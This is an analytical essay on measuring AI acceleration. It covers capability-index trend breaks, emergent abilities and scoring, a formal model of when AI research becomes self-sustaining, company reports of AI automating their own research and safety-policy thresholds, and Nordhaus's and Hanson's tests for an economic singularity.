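The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued for the first kind of explanation in a comment on the report, posted to the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company's pace doubled once, perhaps when it began large-scale training of reasoning models, and the frontier did not become four times as fast as before 2024. The comment does not settle what caused either break, but it shows that a single change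 can appear twice in the frontier data when the record passes from one company to another.

Totals can mislead in a similar way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing roughly 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. Fitting each company's trend separately can reveal this effect.

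Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Globaia's chart. If the earlier trend of 14 points a year had continued from GPT-5's score of 150, the score would have been about 168. The six-point gap is larger than the noise in the worked example, but it comes from one model, which people noticed because it set a record. Distinguishing a new trend from one unusually good model would take several more releases at the higher pace.

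### Jumps made by the measure

A score can also jump when the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single error ruins it, and errors are independent. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Steps at 50% success |
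|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 693 |

A model whose per-step accuracy rises steadily from 90% to 95% still looks almost useless on the 50-step task, and then appears to acquire the skill suddenly as it improves further. The last column works like a time horizon. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals if the error rate only keeps falling by the same percentage each period. The calculation ignores the fact that real models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes.

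This arithmetic became central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller versions' scores. If such jumps were common, the next model might have dangerous skills that earlier ones showed no sign of.

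Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of the jumps. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit had counted as a complete failure. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they could also see that the small models scored above zero. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition models by scoring them harshly.

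Later work suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small model from different random starting points. Only some copies learned a given skill. The proportion that learned it changed smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one copy of each size could see a sudden jump.

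Wei's and Schaeffer's groups were right about different things. An all-or-nothing score can jump without any abrupt change in the model, so a jump should be called a phase change only if it also appears when partial answers earn credit. Partial-credit scores may still not show when a model will get the whole answer right. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues had some success predicting such jumps. They gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear earlier, and used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

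### Test set-ups and practical use

The software around a model can change its score as much as a new model can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

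Astra's standard score of 62.7% was about 33 points above the previous record of about 30%, which Claude Opus 5 set in July. Switching the software added another 37 points without any change in the model, so a chart that used the higher score would show a rise of about 70 points. The 62.7% score is the right one for measuring the pace of progress, because a comparison over time has to hold the set-up constant.

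A jump that comes from scoring or software can still change what people do with a model. Suppose a 50-step task takes an employee an hour, and checking a model's attempt takes ten minutes. If the attempt fails, the employee does the task by hand. Using the model saves time on average only if it succeeds more than one time in six, which requires a reliability of about 96.5% per step. At 90% per step, the employee loses nearly ten minutes per task on average, while at 99% the employee saves about 26 minutes. Even if reliability improves steadily from 90% to 99%, the employer has reason to start using the model only once it passes about 96.5%.

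That point is a conventional threshold for the model but a real one for the employer, and it depends on how long a check takes. If a check took 40 minutes, the machine would have to succeed two times in three, and even 99% reliability per step would not be enough. Likewise, the relevant ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra's users is the one for the software they have. For those with OpenAI's context features, the higher score is the better guide to how Astra handles such puzzles.

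## When would AI research sustain its own acceleration?

The threshold for an intelligence explosion would be the point at which better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. This threshold does not depend on anyone's costs or choice of scale. Economists can state it as a condition on a few numbers, which several groups have tried to estimate since 2025.

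### Deriving the threshold

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R be the effort that goes into improving it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ

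The constant λ says how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. The constant β says how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = A^(−β)·R^λ

When β is above 0, better software lowers this rate, so researchers have to keep adding effort to hold it steady. The rate stays constant if A grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β, called r, is therefore the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

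If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if r is above 1, making growth hyperbolic, and falls if r is below 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, this factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings take 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The table gives the total time in years for β = 1.

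| Doublings | Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | Never | 7.7 |

AI could still improve enormously with r below 1. If automating research cut the time for the first doubling to a month, AI would improve a thousandfold within 20 months with an r of 0.8. For this reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the initial speed-up from automation and the returns to research as separate parameters.

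### Partial automation

People still do much of the research, so effort doesn't yet rise in proportion to software quality. If each doubling of software quality brings s doublings of research effort, R grows as A^s and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λs−β). Growth then speeds up if r·s is above 1, much as a reactor's chain reaction grows when its multiplication factor is above 1.

Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the loop to sustain itself. If r is 2, the loop sustains itself once s passes 0.5, when people may still be doing part of the work. If r is 0.8, the loop is too weak even when s is 1 and AI does everything. Much of the disagreement about "recursive self-improvement" comes from treating these cases as the same. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for growth faster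 than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without people.

Crossing the threshold would not cause a sudden jump in progress. Suppose β is 1 and software quality triples while the number of people and computers stays the same. The growth rate falls by 10% if r·s is 0.9 and rises by 12% if r·s is 1.1. An index that had been rising by 15 points a year would then rise by about 13 or 17, and researchers could need well over a year of readings to tell either change from noise.

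In practice, the number of people and computers keeps growing, which can speed up progress however strong or weak the loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches similar conclusions using a "recursive reproduction number". AI research could begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and rapid progress could occur without any self-amplification.

### What could weaken or strengthen the loop

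Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and most of the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. In the model, s would then fall well below 1 even with no people involved. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

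The loop could also weaken after a promising start. Suppose that training a model has two stages that use the same amount of resources, and AI can improve only one. A tenfold efficiency gain in that stage would make the whole process 1.8 times more efficient, and even eliminating its resource use would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress does accelerate at first, but the acceleration stops unless AI learns to improve the other stage too.

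Estimates based on past progress in AI software may overstate what better software could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Many of the improvements helped large models much more than small ones, so their benefits depended partly on the fact that companies kept buying more computing power.

More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips, data and researchers, so progress could keep accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to sustain it alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop.

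The software loop might also improve only a narrow set of abilities. AI research includes many tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making code run faster. Systems could become much better at these, and so speed up their own development, without improving as much at work that is harder to check.

### Estimates of r

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, published two studies of the software loop. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from past software progress, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In the second study, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

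This range allows almost any outcome. With β = 1 and a first doubling of one year, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling take about 50% longer than the last, while an r of 3.6 leads to the blow-up after 1.2 years. A reader of the LessWrong version worried that the formal model would make crude guesses look like evidence, noting that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

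In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges fell on both sides of 1. They found a self-sustaining loop plausible at face value, but warned that the available measures of research effort and software progress were very imperfect.

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues used this relationship and took both quality and effort to be tripling every year, which gives an r of 1. Other published estimates of software progress give quite different values of r. The table below keeps their figure for research effort and changes only the estimate of software progress. Its last column uses the calculation in the next section.

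| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the strength that the loop would need with what AI companies had reported. They measured ability with Epoch AI's capability index. Their calculation amounts to the following:

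1. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
2. Since r is about 1, the loop sustains itself only if research effort also doubles over those 4.5 points. Each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable benefit.
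4. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

On these figures, r·s is about 0.56, so the loop was not sustaining itself. The true value was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a more productive engineer does not get more chips for experiments. If the real gain in research effort was twofold, each point added about 4%, and r·s was about 0.28.

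But these are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the most recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones. Also, if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the final row of the previous table, only 7% per point is necessary, and the reported 9% would exceed it.

The tenfold estimate fits badly with the rest of the calculation. By the same conversion, it would add 15 points a year to the index, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add another 9 or 10, for a total of 24 or 25. The record on the index rose by only about 15 points a year after April 2024. With a threefold gain in efficiency, the predicted total would be 16 to 18. That closer match supports the conclusion that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole, but Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say that they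 cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.8 times on Cunningham and colleagues' main figures. Both put the loop below the threshold, but they imply very different amounts of warning, because a few good models could provide a 1.8-fold increase, while a 10-fold increase might require a different way of doing research.

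Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel would not close the gap. In the experiments he reviewed, extra agents solved many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems diminished quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, autonomous systems have mostly picked the low-hanging fruit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same comparison. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks that AI research, like mathematics, contains a lot of low-hanging fruit that a persistent machine could collect.

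### How much AI research does AI do?

The companies' own figures show a rapid increase in the use of AI for research. They are all self-reported, and they measure different things.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

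Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. According to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic suggested that other companies could produce the same index with outside validation. Without that validation, the 26 percent figure depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

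Even if the ratings are right, a jump from 1% to 26% exaggerates how suddenly the work changed. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so a modest improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

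OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work.

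OpenAI's other figures suggest that the intern still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so AI may not explain the whole increase. OpenAI had set the goal a year in advance, but it did not publish a test on tasks lasting several days that would let outsiders check whether the goal had been met.

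There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This improvement matters more for sustaining acceleration than faster coding does, because research judgement is one of the bottlenecks that could remain once machines write all the code.

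### From productivity claims to research speed

Estimates of researchers' gains from AI range from less than 2 times to about 12 times. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times with Mythos Preview. In October, they reported gains of about 12 times with the newest internal model, in informal Slack polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

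Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a real fourfold gain in productivity would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. It asks Anthropic to explain what the number means and why the company believes it, and suggests that an outside group run the surveys. A researcher who finishes a task in a quarter of the time may use the time saved for more tasks of little value, or may have to wait for an experiment.

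Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if this code was as useful and concise as before, each researcher's total output more than doubled. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code or more code of marginal value. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

The best outside evidence is METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic nearly doubled. METR investigated from August to October 2026 and estimated that the true speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval around the index result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

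If the guess is right, AI raised the pace of progress by about 70%. That would be a large effect, but it would not show that r·s had passed 1. A tool that made research 70% faster once and then never improved would produce the same figures for the past year. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising even if the number of people and chips stayed the same, and METR could not observe that because Anthropic was adding both.

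METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, though its researchers changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and were not confident in this. They also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, people remained in control of the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

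Some sceptics questioned the cause of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, cites their point that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because companies also spend heavily on experiments and on running AI researchers. The report does weaken one of Naam's September arguments, that there was no sign yet of an acceleration.

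### Thresholds that developers set in advance

AI companies set their own thresholds for AI research in their safety policies, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. The table summarises the versions in force during 2025.

| Company | Threshold | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A reliable measure of researchers' output |
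| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Tests of unreleased systems, or the dates when internal models were ready |
| Anthropic, lower level | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Trials on real research jobs |
| Anthropic, higher level | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year | Training compute and software efficiency of unreleased models |
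| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than historical rates | A number for "substantially" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Trials that replace a whole team |

OpenAI labelled the first part of its "Critical" threshold a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. The second is met only after new models have arrived five times as fast for several months, and by then OpenAI would already have built several generations of them. The first could give earlier warning, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as a superhuman research scientist.

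All of these thresholds differ from the condition r·s > 1. A company can cross the speed thresholds by adding money and computing power, and it can cross the automation thresholds while returns diminish. It could also pass r·s = 1 before reaching any of them. In a related objection, METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report said the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

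By late 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That autumn, the company still estimated a speed-up of less than twofold. Its estimate was at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and later 1.7 times. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition. A few days later, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company already met it.

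Whether progress has passed the threshold could depend on the baseline and unit used. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the latest pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's index rose by only 8.3 points a year before April 2024, so if Anthropic's version uses the same scale, its recent rise of 29 points a year is about 3.5 times the older pace. But the 2025 policy measured progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, and put two years of average progress at roughly a 1,000-fold increase. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 29 points correspond to only about a 90-fold increase, so a year of progress that would be far beyond the threshold when compared with the index's older pace would fall far short of it in effective compute.

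Outsiders cannot settle this from public information. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a further report on where the company stood against its own policy. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Those evaluators could then check whether the threshold has been met without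 the company publishing the details, provided it lets them report what they find.

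## Would a singularity show in economic statistics?

National accounts are public, unlike an AI company's unreleased models, and the economist William Nordhaus proposed using them to test for a singularity. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes a singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing would spread through the economy and make it grow ever faster. Nordhaus set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, which would double output in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%. The 20% figure is a convention, but he chose it in advance.

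### How steady innovation could produce explosive growth

Rapid progress in computing need not make an economy grow quickly, because production also needs materials, energy and labour. In Nordhaus's model, the effect on growth depends on how easily firms can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If information capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the amount they use per worker by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the quantity rises by more than the price falls, so information capital takes a growing share of income. When σ is below 1, its share shrinks, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

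Let A be the quality of information capital, K its quantity, L the amount of labour and α capital's share of income. Then

growth of output = α·(growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α)·(growth of L)

If σ is above 1, α climbs towards 1 and output approaches c·A·K, where c is a constant. Firms invest a fraction s of output in new capital, so K grows at the rate s·c·A, ignoring wear and tear. If A improves at a steady rate h, output grows at

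h + s·c·A

This rate keeps rising because A does. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore doesn't need AI to do any AI research. It also has no singularity in the mathematical sense, since output is finite at every date.

Nordhaus (2017), a revised version of the paper, simulates an economy with a fixed amount of labour, a σ of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on the chart. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. For example, if output rises fiftyfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, total pay still rises about seventeenfold.

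In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. For the share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's must rise sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. That ratio is proportional to (A·K/L)^((σ−1)/σ). With a σ of 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker, A·K/L, must grow by a factor of 6^5, or about 7,800.

| σ | Necessary increase in effective capital per worker | Years at 10% a year |
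|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No increase is enough | Never |
| 1.1 | 363 million times | 207 |
| 1.25 | 7,776 times | 94 |
| 1.5 | 216 times | 56 |
| 2 | 36 times | 38 |

The last column counts only improvements in quality. Firms also buy more capital as the economy grows, which shortens the wait.

Other growth models also typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, because more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such predictions depend on knife-edge conditions. With slightly diminishing returns to capital, growth settles at a finite rate, and with slightly increasing returns it goes to infinity. Nordhaus's model has a knife-edge at a σ of 1, but it matters less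 than it seems, because an economy just above that value would take centuries to behave differently from one just below it.

### The six tests

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data. The list follows the 2017 version, which replaced the two original tests on wages and the price of capital goods.

1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should be above 1. Recent studies had put it anywhere from 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08, or 0.66 if he allowed for a steady trend in technology that favoured one of the two. He called the result ambiguous.
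2. Productivity growth should be rising. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only about 1.0% a year in 2000–14.
3. Capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. It had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.
4. The stock of capital should grow faster and faster relative to output. In fact the ratio had been falling slowly since 1960.
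5. Information capital should make up a growing share of all capital. Intellectual property, which includes software, rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, but the share of information-processing equipment fell after 1990. At this pace, information capital would not dominate for more than a century.
6. If official statistics were missing big improvements in computing, productivity should appear to accelerate in the industries that use computers. An airline with much better software than the statistics recorded, for example, would seem to be producing more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general acceleration of this kind up to 2014.

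Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because four tests were negative or ambiguous and the two positive ones pointed to a date about a century away. He called this conclusion "tentative" in his 2021 article, according to the extract in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), and offered the tests as an early warning.

Nordhaus separately estimated how much growth official statistics might miss, but he made an arithmetic error. He supposed that they understated productivity growth by 10% a year in the information technology that consumers buy, which makes up about 2.5% of the economy. He put the effect on overall growth at 0.025% a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. An understatement of that size is a noticeable part of ordinary productivity growth, but far too small to hide growth of 20%.

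The century-long extrapolations are more doubtful. They assume that machines will keep replacing workers about as readily as they did between 1960 and 2014, whereas people who expect a singularity think AI will substitute for labour much better than earlier machines did. In the table above, raising σ from 1.25 to 2 cuts the wait from 94 years to 38, and estimates of σ from past data cannot rule out such a rise. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus had combined fairly short-term data with an opinionated model, but still thought that slow productivity growth was evidence against a singularity soon.

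### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests on productivity, capital's share and information capital every month. It drops the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular, reliable estimates of them. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because an economy that ran on capital alone could get more and more output from each unit of capital. Nordhaus's formula supports this decision. When output is c·A·K, the ratio of K to output falls as A improves, and the ratio of quality-adjusted capital, A·K, to output levels off at 1/c. The failure of his fourth test was therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

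The table combines the Stanford assessment of July 2026 with official third-quarter figures for American business outside farming, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Latest evidence | Change from before |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Up 2.2% a year since late 2019 | Faster than the 1.5% of 2007–19 |
| Total factor productivity | No break from recent growth | None |
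| Income not paid to labour | 47.0% of output | Highest since the series began in 1947 |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Still rising | Continues an old trend |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of equipment | Back to the level of the early 2000s | Recovery |
| Real hourly pay | Up 1.0% over the year | No sign of explosive growth |

The rise in productivity growth is real progress, but it is hard to credit to AI. The business cycle in the first row began three years before ChatGPT appeared and includes the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest year's growth, which was slightly slower than the average since 2019. If AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy, the latest year should have been among the fastest.

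Early figures are also unreliable. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put second-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, but by November it had raised the figure to 2.1%. A revision in March mattered more. It showed that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than the bureau had thought, which helped raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. More than a quarter of the improvement over the previous cycle therefore appeared only after this revision.

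Capital's share has changed more, but its rise also began long before modern AI. If it kept rising from 47% at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2096, almost the same date as in his original projection. Capital income in these figures includes depreciation, interest and some of what self-employed people earn, so a falling labour share does not prove that machines have replaced workers.

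The Stanford tracker grades 12 indicators. In July 2026 it found strong evidence of a transformation in two of them (capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of capital), mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six. It concluded that there was no decisive evidence overall. The tracker compares each indicator's recent values with its 2010 level, so an indicator that only continues an old upward trend can be graded as strong. This is a reasonable way to check whether the economy is moving in the predicted direction, but it can't show whether AI changed the trend.

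### Hanson's growth modes

Nordhaus looked for a transition in a few decades of American data, while Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked at two million years of world output. He described history as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. The doubling times, in the round figures he has often used, are as follows.

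| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | About 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next mode, if it speeds up by a similar factor | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 280 times |

Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time of days rather than years. If output doubled every two months, it would nearly triple in a quarter, before statisticians published their first estimate for that quarter.

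How abruptly a new growth mode appears depends on whether it replaces the old one or complements it. In Hanson's model, farming replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution a smoother transition than the shift to farming. A mode that replaced industrial work would therefore appear in output figures with less warning than one that complemented it.

The inference rests on only two speed-ups, by factors of 280 and 60. If their logarithms are random draws from a bell curve, the standard 90% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about 14 minutes to 500 years. So two cases barely support a forecast that growth will accelerate at all, let alone by how much.

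Hanson's own forecasts also varied widely. In June 1998, his *Long-Run Growth Trends* forecast a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. His *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, used a model of investment instead and put the transition about a century and a half away.

The early data are also weak. According to Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long span, but he relied mainly on a series by the economist Brad De Long. Hanson explained that De Long had used population figures to extend the series into prehistory, when nobody recorded output. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration rather than separate modes. Hyperbolic population growth, for instance, would also have made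 each period shorter and faster than the last. The difference matters because a new mode could start during steady growth, without the warning that continuous acceleration should give as growth speeds up.

### Why output might move late

The main objection to using economic statistics is that they lag behind technological change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and firms may need years to reorganise around AI. In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson still found many businesses using AI minimally, Fortune (2026) reported. He also found a few "power users" who had automated whole processes and finished work in hours instead of weeks. Such a small group can hardly affect national figures. If firms that produce 2% of output doubled their productivity in a year, total output would rise by only 2%.

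Brynjolfsson also argues that statistics understate productivity while firms are preparing to use a new technology and overstate it later, a pattern he calls the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and the firm then assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures. Output falls to 90 units, so productivity seems to drop by 10%, although the ten employees are doing valuable work that the accounts do not record. When the new procedures are ready, all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen by 28% from its low point, but the real gain from the original level is 15%.

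This example is a reason for patience when measured growth is slow and for caution when it picks up. Brynjolfsson believes that a productivity revival has begun and that AI is moving from experiments to practical use. If he is right, some of the revival will be a delayed return on earlier work, and the growth rate will overstate how fast the economy is improving.

Anyone who argues that a technology's effects will show up in the statistics later also needs to say by when, because otherwise the argument could be used to defend any forecast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes Ray Kurzweil admitting in 2024 that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, although he would have expected information technology to speed it up. He called this a great economic mystery.

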